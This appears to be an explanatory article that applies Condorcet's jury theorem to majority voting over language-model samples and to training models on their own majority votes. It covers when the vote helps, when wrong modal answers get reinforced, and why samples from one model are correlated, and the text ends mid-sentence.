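# Limits of the Condorcet jury theorem when language models train on their own majority votes

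## The jury theorem, the majority vote and the training loop

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published it in 1785, and political theorists still argue over how much support it lends to democracy. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can give different answers when asked the same question many times, and researchers have found that its most common answer is right more often than a single one. They have also trained models on these votes, using the most common answer in place of an answer key. Since 2025 they have done this in a continuous loop, in which the newly trained model casts the next round of votes. The method is attractive because answer keys take human labour to produce,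 and nobody has them for the hardest questions. Whether it is sound depends a good deal on how far a theorem about many jurors applies to one model that casts every vote.

### Condorcet's theorem

In the jury theorem, voters choose between two possible answers to a question, one of them correct, and the number of voters $n$ is odd so that no tie can occur. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$ and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the odds for any other.

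The majority is right when at least $(n+1)/2$ of the voters are right. Any particular pattern of $k$ right votes and $n-k$ wrong ones has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts how many such patterns there are. Adding up all the winning cases gives the probability of a correct majority:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

$P_n$ therefore increases with odd $n$ and tends to 1 as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.6$, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 64.8%, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

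The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.6$, the expected share of correct votes is 60% whatever the size of the group, but the spread around that figure shrinks as the group grows, because independent errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The standard deviation of the share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 15 percentage points with 11 voters and 5 points with 101. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 50%, ten points under its expected value. That drop is less than one standard deviation with 11 voters, so it happens fairly often, but it is about two standard deviations with 101.

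There is also a short argument for the first conclusion, which Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, set out by adding voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only where the existing majority rests on a single vote. If that majority is right, both newcomers must be wrong to overturn it; if it is wrong, both must be right to rescue it. Rescues turn out to be more frequent than upsets, and for $n = 2m+1$ the net gain is

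$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.6$, this expression equals 0.048 when the jury grows from one voter to three, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. The expression has the same sign as its last factor, $2p-1$, so a larger jury helps only when $p$ is above one half.

Condorcet's result was forgotten after his death, until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. Its reception since then has been mixed. Because real voters hear the same witnesses and can be misled by the same evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the claim that larger groups do better but rejects the claim that very large ones become infallible.

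### From jurors to samples

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random based on those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor likelier tokens, so if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 94% and 6%. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated runs then give the same text, so a vote needs a temperature above zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range.

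A sample, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete answer obtained by such random draws. On a mathematics problem, a sample is usually written reasoning that ends in a result. Two samples seldom match word for word, so a small program first extracts the final answer from each, for instance by reading whatever follows the words "The answer is". The majority vote is the most frequent final answer. Strictly, this is plurality voting, since a problem can have any number of wrong answers and the winner may hold well under half the votes. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting in 2001.

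*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency. The researchers drew 40 samples per question and took the majority vote, without any training. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The researchers also tried giving more weight to samples that the model rated as more probable. After correction for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, about the same as the unweighted vote, because the model rated nearly all of its samples as similarly likely. They hypothesized that voting helps because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

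The usual textbook explanation is Condorcet's, with samples in place of jurors. If each sample is right with probability above one half, a large enough vote is almost certainly right. Here $p$ is the per-question accuracy, the probability that one sample from the model answers a particular question correctly. It varies by question, so a model that scores 60% on a test may be almost always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. All the samples come from the same parameters, so they share whatever systematic errors those parameters hold. A large vote reliably returns the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that question in the long run. When the vote is incorrect, the question has a wrong majority.

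### Training on the vote

Self-consistency does not change the model, so every new question requires another batch of samples. An obvious next step is to train the model to give the majority answer on its first attempt. Before 2025, researchers had tried this by fine-tuning models on their own majority answers, typically for one round or a few. Two groups then turned it into a continuous loop of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training, or SRT. Both groups reported large gains in accuracy, but the SRT group also saw a collapse when training went on too long.

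The loop is easiest to follow on one question, such as a competition problem with a whole-number answer that nobody has supplied.

1. The current model produces eight samples. Their final answers are 12, 18, 12, 9, 18, 24, 12 and 30.
2. The program counts the answers. 12 wins with three votes out of eight and becomes the pseudo-label, which means that training treats it as if it were the correct answer.
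3. Each sample that ends in 12 receives a reward of 1. The other five receive 0.
4. The program subtracts the group average, 3/8 or 0.375, from every reward. The three samples ending in 12 now stand at +0.625 and the other five at −0.375. These differences are the samples' advantages.
5. The program changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the samples with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.
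6. The loop starts again with the changed model, which produces new samples and holds a new vote.

The subtraction in step 4 turns an absolute score into a comparison within the group. This step is central to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that TTRL uses. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here would scale the advantages to about +1.29 and −0.77. Only questions on which the samples disagree contribute to the update. If all eight samples had answered 12, every reward would have equalled the average and every advantage would have been zero.

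For step 5, write $x$ for the question, $y_j$ for the $j$-th sample, $A_j$ for its advantage, and $\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that sample. In the notation of Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the question's contribution to the update is

$$g = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

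The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log probability of sample $j$ fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The advantage applies to the sample's whole text, so a sample that reached 12 through a blunder gets the same advantage as one that reached it by sound reasoning.

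In practice, a single update sums contributions from many questions. SRT normally uses 16 questions with 32 samples each, and Wilson and colleagues use 256 questions with 16 samples each. TTRL draws 64 samples per question for the vote but trains on only 32 of them to save computation. The two founding versions, TTRL and SRT, also differ in their training questions. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, while most SRT experiments train on one collection of problems and test on others. In SRT, samples from which the program can extract no answer don't count in the vote, and a question with no extractable answers is left out of the update.

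None of the six steps uses the correct answer. If the program looked it up in an answer key at step 2 instead of counting votes, it would be doing gold-label training, the standard against which researchers measure vote-based training. The two methods give different rewards only on questions where the majority is wrong.

Step 6 takes the procedure outside Condorcet's setting, where jurors vote only once, because it changes the model after each vote. If the update works as intended, the model becomes slightly more likely to answer 12, and the next vote on this question is more likely to return 12 again, whether or not 12 is correct.

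### Four measures of success

Researchers track such training with four metrics. All four require the correct answers, so the training loop itself does not use them.

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample, averaged over the questions of a test. Because one sample is noisy, evaluators usually estimate pass@1 from several; Zuo and colleagues use 16 per question in their main experiments. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority vote over $k$ samples. Maj@k minus pass@1 is the accuracy that voting adds. A model that only learned to reproduce its own initial votes would end with a pass@1 equal to its initial maj@k.

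The other two numbers describe the training signal. Label accuracy is the share of training questions whose pseudo-label is correct, so it amounts to maj@k on those questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines reward accuracy as the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the correct answer.

The eight samples above give quite different values depending on which answer is correct. The table shows three possible correct answers: 12, which won the vote; 18, which came second; and 40, which no sample gave.

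| | Correct answer 12 | Correct answer 18 | Correct answer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, estimated from the eight samples | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 |
| Maj@8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | 8/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

If the correct answer is 18, five rewards are wrong. The three samples ending in 12 should not have received a 1, and the two ending in 18 should have. The samples ending in 9, 24 and 30 correctly receive 0. Training on gold labels would have given the two correct samples an advantage of +0.75. Training on the majority vote gives them −0.375, so the update makes the correct solutions less probable.

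If the correct answer is 40, only the three samples ending in 12 get the wrong reward, and reward accuracy rises to 5/8 although the model is now further from solving the problem. A wrong sample correctly gets 0 whenever it disagrees with the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Reward accuracy can therefore be high while label accuracy is low, and a high value does not by itself mean that the update moves the model towards the correct answer. With gold labels, all eight samples would have earned 0 and every advantage would have been zero, so this question would not have changed the model, but training on the vote still pushes it towards 12.

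When the majority answer to a single question is wrong, training on it does harm, and drawing more samples doesn't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger vote settles more firmly on the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. But Wilson and colleagues find that when the contributions of many questions are added up, including those with wrong majorities, the update from votes points on average in the same direction as the update from an answer key. When does training on majority votes make a model more accurate, and when does it reinforce the model's mistakes?

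## Questions on which the correct answer is in the minority

Condorcet's result holds for voters who are right more often than not. A language model can meet that condition on one question and fail it on the next. Suppose a model answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of its samples and incorrectly in the other 60%. Taking more samples then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that if each voter has a 60% chance of choosing one option and a 40% chance of choosing the other, the first option wins about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. On this question, then, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 samples about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

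The formula for adding voters two at a time gives the same result. At $p = 0.4$, going from one sample to three lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%, and every further pair lowers it again. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call this the sting in the theorem's tail. It has long made political theorists wary of basing the case for democracy on the theorem, because it is hard to check whether voters are better than random.

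Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting lowered accuracy on many questions, but each loss was limited in size. If the correct answer trails, it has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. If it leads narrowly among four options, it may start from little more than 25%, and voting can add almost 75 points. The largest loss Bahuguna measured was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70. Both models are weak on this test, where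 guessing would score 25%, and reversals should be rarer on easier material. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that voting helped on the easy ones and was neutral or harmful on the hard ones.

### The threshold with more than two answers

Most questions in majority-vote training have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely winner even if its probability is below one half. List and Goodin consider voters who choose independently from the same probability distribution over $k$ options. If the correct option is more probable than any single wrong option, it is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the vote shares in a large vote are close to the underlying probabilities, so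 the most probable option gets the most votes.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 35% of samples and three wrong answers in 25%, 20% and 20%. A single sample is usually wrong, but by a normal approximation a vote of 256 samples is right about 98% of the time. On another question, the model gives the correct answer in 40% of samples, one wrong answer in 45% and another in 15%. Single samples are more accurate on this question, but voting usually picks the wrong answer. The correct answer wins about a third of the time with 64 samples, a fifth of the time with 256 and 4% of the time with 1,024.

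The model's accuracy on a question often doesn't determine whether the correct answer wins the vote. Accuracy above one half is enough, because no wrong answer can then be as likely. With $k$ possible answers, accuracy of $1/k$ or less is too low, because at least one wrong answer must be at least as likely as the correct one. Between those limits, the outcome depends on how the model's errors are spread across the wrong answers. A wrong answer can therefore win on a multiple-choice test even when accuracy is better than chance. In Goodin and Estlund's example with four options, voters choose the correct one with probability 0.3, better than the 0.25 of a random guess, but choose one of the wrong ones with probability 0.4.

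On real data the gap between the two thresholds is large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it won the vote on 45%. On more than half of the problems where it won, most samples were wrong, and the correct answer won because the wrong ones were scattered. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so on 43% the model produced it but it lost the vote.

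Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures how much wrong answers scatter by using a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples on the same question give the same wrong answer. In the two invented questions above, the index would be 0.34 where the vote succeeds and 0.63 where it fails. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, switching their written reasoning on and off without changing the weights. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Nine of these had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors, and the index stayed higher in all nine when only those questions were counted, so the result doesn't come just from the two modes failing on different questions. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the smaller model's index from 0.379 to 0.509.

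The index bounds the share of samples that the correct answer needs to take the lead. If the index on a question is $C$, the leading wrong answer holds between $C$ and $\sqrt{C}$ of the wrong samples. The correct answer's threshold is therefore between 27% and 38% of all samples at an index of 0.379, and between 34% and 42% at 0.509. Reasoning raises the threshold, but the correct answer also reaches it more often. The average share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

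### Wrong modal answers and unlucky draws

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model's modal answer is wrong. It can also be wrong because of an unlucky draw, when the model prefers the correct answer but the samples happen to contain more copies of another. In their analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues separate these two causes exactly. They take a question with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of independent samples, and define three quantities:

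- $B$ is 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- $V$ is the probability that the vote over $m$ samples misses the modal answer. They call this finite-rollout variation.
- $U$ is the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong.

The three are related by

$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

If the modal answer is right, $B = 0$ and the formula reduces to $U = V$, so the label is wrong only when the vote misses the modal answer by chance. If the modal answer is wrong, $B = 1$ and $U = 1 - V$. With only two possible answers, the label is then correct only if chance gives the other answer a majority. On the yes-or-no question with $p = 0.4$, 11 samples give $V \approx 0.25$ and a wrong label about 75% of the time.

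Wang and colleagues then use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, to show that

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

The bound is loose. At $p = 0.4$ or $p = 0.6$ it is 0.80 for 11 samples and 0.13 for 101, while the true values are about 0.25 and 0.02. But it shows that $V$ shrinks exponentially as samples are added, at a rate that depends on the distance between $p$ and one half, whichever side $p$ is on. $B$ doesn't depend on $m$. Extra samples therefore make unlucky draws rarer but don't correct a wrong modal answer. When the modal answer is wrong, they make a correct label less likely, because they also reduce the chance of a lucky draw in which the correct answer wins the vote.

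Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and its probability $p$ of answering correctly is 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30. Labels from a single sample would be wrong on 46 questions on average. A majority vote of 11 samples reduces that to about 40, and a vote of 101 to about 31. More samples can't reduce it below 30, because the model prefers the wrong answer on 30 questions. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that if every question's $p$ is at least some fixed distance from one half, the expected share of wrong labels converges to the share of questions with $p$ below one half as the number of samples grows.

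With more than two answers, the formula for $U$ no longer holds, because a vote that does not give a wrong modal answer may give a different wrong answer. But Bay and Yearick prove that the limit still holds for any number of answers: the accuracy of the vote converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, as long as no question has a tie for first place. They call this share the modal ceiling. In the MATH-500 data, the vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and hardly changed between 64 and 256.

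Jury theorists found a similar limit before anyone applied it to language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in which voters' competence depends on circumstances, such as whether the evidence misleads them. The majority in a very large group is then almost always right when the circumstances favour the truth, almost always wrong when they favour error, and right about half the time when they favour neither.

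A trainer generally can't tell which questions have a wrong modal answer without outside information. Wang and colleagues accept this and design their training method to limit only the harm from unlucky draws.

### Close contests

Unlucky draws are a small problem when one answer is far ahead and a stubborn one when two answers are nearly level. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a normal approximation that makes the difference easy to calculate. Score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If the two answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the score has mean $\delta = p_1 - p_2$ and variance $\sigma^2 = p_1 + p_2 - \delta^2$. After $n$ samples, the modal answer is ahead of the runner-up with probability of about

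$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If one answer has 36% of the probability and a rival has 34%, with the rest spread thinly over many others, the first answer wins a vote of 64 samples, the number TTRL uses, only about 58% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take around 4,700 samples. The win rate depends on the gap multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the samples needed. List and Goodin found the same slow improvement in electorates. With 1,001 voters and probabilities of 0.34 for the correct option and 0.33 for each of two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright less than half the time.

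The table applies the approximation to four questions. In each, the remaining samples are spread over many rare answers.

| Correct answer's share | Leading wrong answer's share | Wrong label, 64 samples | Wrong label, 1,024 samples | Wrong label, 4,096 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 36% | 34% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| 34% | 36% | 58% | 78% | 94% |
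| 20% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In both close contests, the 64-sample label is not much better than a coin toss, although the modal answer is right in one and wrong in the other. If the label is wrong, a fresh set of 64 samples may well reverse it. As long as the model hardly changes between votes, training on such a question pushes it towards one answer on one pass and towards the other on the next. On the question with a 20% to 60% split, however, the label is wrong on practically every draw, and every update pushes the model towards the same mistake.

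A single test can contain both kinds of question. Wang and colleagues used a small mathematics model to draw 32 samples for each of 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. On some problems nearly all the samples agreed, while on others the answers varied so much that drawing new samples could easily change the label. When they trained the same model with votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples, the larger votes gave steadier labels and a steadier rise in accuracy, as one would expect from reducing $V$.

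### What a certificate guarantees

Anyone who votes with samples has to decide when to stop drawing them without knowing beforehand the gap $\delta$ between the two leading answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that with $k$ possible answers, a vote over $n$ samples misses the modal answer with probability at most $(k-1)e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, so if $\delta$ were known, one could pick $n$ to make that probability as small as desired. Stopping as soon as the lead looks convincing is risky, since a lead due to chance will sometimes look convincing for a while.

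The proposed solution is a stopping rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate, which works like two running bets on the current leading answer, one against the runner-up and one against all other answers combined.

1. Each bet starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each new sample, the program notes which answer leads and which comes second.
3. If the new sample gives the leader's answer, both stakes grow. If it gives the runner-up's answer, the stake against the runner-up shrinks, and if it gives any other answer, the stake against the rest shrinks.
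4. Sampling stops when both stakes have reached $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user will accept. For an error rate of 10%, both must reach 10.

If the leader isn't really ahead, the bets are fair at best, so on average the stakes can't grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, however often the program looks at it. The number of samples needed is roughly

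$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

At an error rate of 10%, this gives about 23 samples for a 60% to 20% split and about 8,000 for a 36% to 34% split.

All of this concerns the model's modal answer, the one it considers most probable. When Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that a certain number of samples makes the vote correct with high probability, "correct" means equal to the modal answer. They target this answer because a model that can rely only on its own uncertainty minimizes its expected error by choosing it. But that expected error is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so the argument applies to the true answer only if an answer's share of the samples matches its chance of being right.

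In one of the two invented questions from earlier, the model gives the wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct one 40%. After roughly 1,600 samples, the rule will most likely issue a certificate for the wrong answer, as designed, because that answer is the modal one. In the other question, the correct answer has 35% and its rivals have 25%, 20% and 20%. A vote over many samples would pick the correct answer, but the basic version of the rule will most likely never issue a certificate, because the leader has to beat the third and fourth answers combined, which hold 40%. A more general version avoids this problem by tracking several rivals separately.

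Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also tested the rule on MATH-500. Before any training on votes, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over 100 samples per problem was right on 36.6% of the problems. With the stopping rule at a 10% error rate, it was right on 36.8% and used 86.5 samples on average. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 62.2% either way, and the stopping rule used 74.9 samples on average. These figures include problems on which the program used all 100 samples without reaching a certificate, so they don't measure how often certified answers are correct. They do show that the rule reaches the same vote with fewer samples, as its designers intended.

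Goodin and Estlund describe the same problem in elections, where a clear result can be wrong. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40, and the voters are independent and equally competent, each voter's probability of being right is either about 0.6 or about 0.4, and the count fits both equally well. Goodin and Estlund allow that people inclined to trust their fellow citizens may reasonably put more faith in a landslide, because 30% competence is harder to believe than 49.9%. But very lopsided votes make them doubt that the voters were independent. Their example is the US Senate's 88 to 2 vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which opened the way to full-scale war in Vietnam. They find it hard to believe that senators were either 98% or only 2% reliable on the matter, and think it more likely that nearly all of them relied on one misleading source, President Johnson.

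## Why samples from one model are not independent jurors

Samples from a language model rely on a common source even more plainly than the senators did, because the same parameters produce every vote. Papers on majority-vote training nevertheless describe the samples as independent and identically distributed. *CoRE* (2026), which looks for better ways to choose the pseudo-label in TTRL, describes them this way in its problem setup. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini disagree in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), for which they sampled a model repeatedly to build a database of food ingredients. They argue that samples share the model's weights and training data, so a systematic mistake appears in all of them and does not average out.

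Both sides are right, because they hold different things fixed.

### One question or many

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2. The software draws each sample with fresh random numbers, so for anyone who knows that probability, seeing one wrong answer doesn't change the odds for the next. The samples are conditionally independent, given the model and the question. The proof by Wang and colleagues relies on this kind of independence, and it fixes the prompt before treating the votes as coin tosses. The model's systematic mistake still lowers the probability that each sample is right, but it doesn't create dependence between samples in this sense.

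Suppose someone picks a test question at random without knowing how hard it is. A wrong first sample is evidence that the question is hard, which makes a wrong second sample more likely. The samples are therefore unconditionally correlated, even though neither influenced the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about elections, where a secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another but doesn't remove the effect of shared evidence.

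Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of correlation in the MATH-500 data, which come from five separate runs of 256 samples per problem. If something in a run had affected all its samples on a problem, the success rate on that problem would have varied between runs by more than chance would explain. It hardly did, and the correlation from this source was about 0.0007. The correlation from some problems being harder than others was about 0.40.

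### The correlation between two samples

The size of the second kind of correlation follows from how much accuracy varies between questions. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ equal 1 if the first and second samples are correct and 0 if they are wrong. The per-question accuracy $p$ varies from question to question and has mean $\bar p$. On a question with accuracy $p$, both samples are correct with probability $p^2$, because they are independent once the question is fixed. Averaged over questions, that probability is $E[p^2]$, so the covariance is

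$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = E[p^2] - \bar p^{\,2} = \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

A single sample has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and dividing by it gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If the model is equally accurate on every question, $\rho$ is 0. If it always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, $\rho$ is 1.

Suppose a model has accuracy 0.8 on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and 0.2 on the other 30%. Its mean accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. The variance of $p$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.0756$, and $\rho = 0.0756/0.2356 \approx 0.32$. On a randomly chosen question, a second sample is correct 74% of the time if the first was correct, but only 42% of the time if the first was wrong. This gap of 32 percentage points equals $\rho$.

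As the number of samples grows, the majority vote's accuracy levels off at 70%, because the vote is right on almost every question that the model usually answers correctly and wrong on almost all the others. Putting the mean accuracy, $p = 0.62$, into Condorcet's formula would instead predict that a large vote is nearly perfect.

| Samples per question | Condorcet's formula with $p = 0.62$ | Actual accuracy of the vote |
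|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% |
| 11 | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% |

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, found errors of this size in real data. They drew 32 samples per question from three models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and counted a vote as correct only if more than half of the samples were correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had a mean accuracy of 79%, the formula predicted 100% and the vote scored 81.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicted 99.9% and the vote scored 79.3%. Mistral-7B was right in about 43% of its samples, so the formula predicted that voting would lower its accuracy to 20.6%. The vote scored 42.4%, because the model's accuracy was well above one half on many questions even though its mean accuracy was below one half.

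### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express such correlation. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from different households, and Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much less. Bay and Yearick apply it by treating a question as the household and its samples as the members. The variance of the share of correct samples adds up $n$ single variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

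$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\right) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent votes would have, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches an upper limit of $1/\rho$, which is about 3.1 in the example. There, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.8 for three samples, 2.6 for 11 and 3.1 for 101. Yu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, so its 32 samples are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes.

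Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, start from the same formula but set the correlation between separately drawn samples to zero "by construction", so 32 samples count as 32 independent votes. This doesn't contradict the other paper, because the correlation is zero for a single given question and 0.59 for a question picked at random from GSM8K.

Bay and Yearick analysed published data with 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models on two mathematics benchmarks and found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. For estimating a model's average accuracy on such a benchmark, the effective number of independent samples in 10,000 samples of one problem is about two. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore learns more by adding problems than by adding samples.

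The effective number of votes does not determine the accuracy of the vote. A majority of three independent jurors with $p = 0.62$ would be right 68% of the time, which is close to the 70% in the example only by coincidence. The three sets of yes-or-no questions below have the same mean accuracy and the same correlation, so they have the same effective number of votes.

| Easier questions | Harder questions | Mean accuracy | $\rho$ | Accuracy of a very large vote |
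|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at $p \approx 0.757$ | 20% at $p \approx 0.070$ | 0.62 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 70% at $p = 0.8$ | 30% at $p = 0.2$ | 0.62 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 50% at $p \approx 0.895$ | 50% at $p \approx 0.345$ | 0.62 | 0.32 | 50% |

In the last set, voting lowers accuracy from 62% to 50%. The correlation measures how widely $p$ varies, but the vote's accuracy depends on how many questions have $p$ above one half and how many have it below. Bay and Yearick therefore treat the limits on $n_{\text{eff}}$ and on the vote's accuracy as separate results, and call the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ exact only for the share of correct samples.

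Bertalanič and Fortuna put an effective number into Condorcet's formula as an approximation. They report that it works well on multiple-choice tests but is off by up to about 7 percentage points for teams that mix different models. Yu and colleagues instead assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve with the measured mean and correlation. This lets them estimate the share of questions with $p$ above one half, which the correlation alone does not give. Their predictions for 32 samples came within 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points of the actual scores. When they fitted the curve to four samples per question on half of the questions and predicted the other half, the error was 3.3 to 4.8 points, against 18 to 24 for Condorcet's formula.

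### Why competence and independence don't hold together

Philosophers had found the same ambiguity in the jury theorem itself. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that the plausible arguments for competence and independence concern different things. The argument for competence is about cases in general, where judges are usually right because misleading cases are the exception. The argument for independence is about a single case, where nothing could link the judges' votes once the evidence and deliberation are fixed. Dietrich writes that "one cannot have it both ways", and separates two versions of the theorem.

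The fixed-problem version considers one case and holds constant all the common causes of the votes, including the shared evidence and even the temperature of the courtroom. Independence is then a safe assumption. Competence on this case may or may not hold, and an observer usually can't find out. It fails if the evidence is misleading, for example because an innocent defendant has confessed to protect someone else, and an observer would have to know the correct verdict to know that the evidence is misleading.

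In the variable-problem version, the case is drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials. Most voters are then competent, and Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse their judgments. But the votes are not independent. If a defendant is guilty and 99 of the first 100 voters get it wrong, the evidence is probably misleading, so the next voter is probably wrong too.

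A model's benchmark score of 62% describes its accuracy on questions in general, while its 101 samples are independent on a single question. Combining these two facts therefore doesn't show that the majority vote on that question is 99% reliable. Reversing bad judgments isn't an available remedy either, because it requires feedback on past answers, which majority-vote training lacks.

### A jury theorem for easy and hard questions

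The theorem mentioned earlier, in which voters' competence depends on the circumstances, has premises that can hold together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who proved it in the preprint of *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, keep the independence of the fixed-problem version. They assume:

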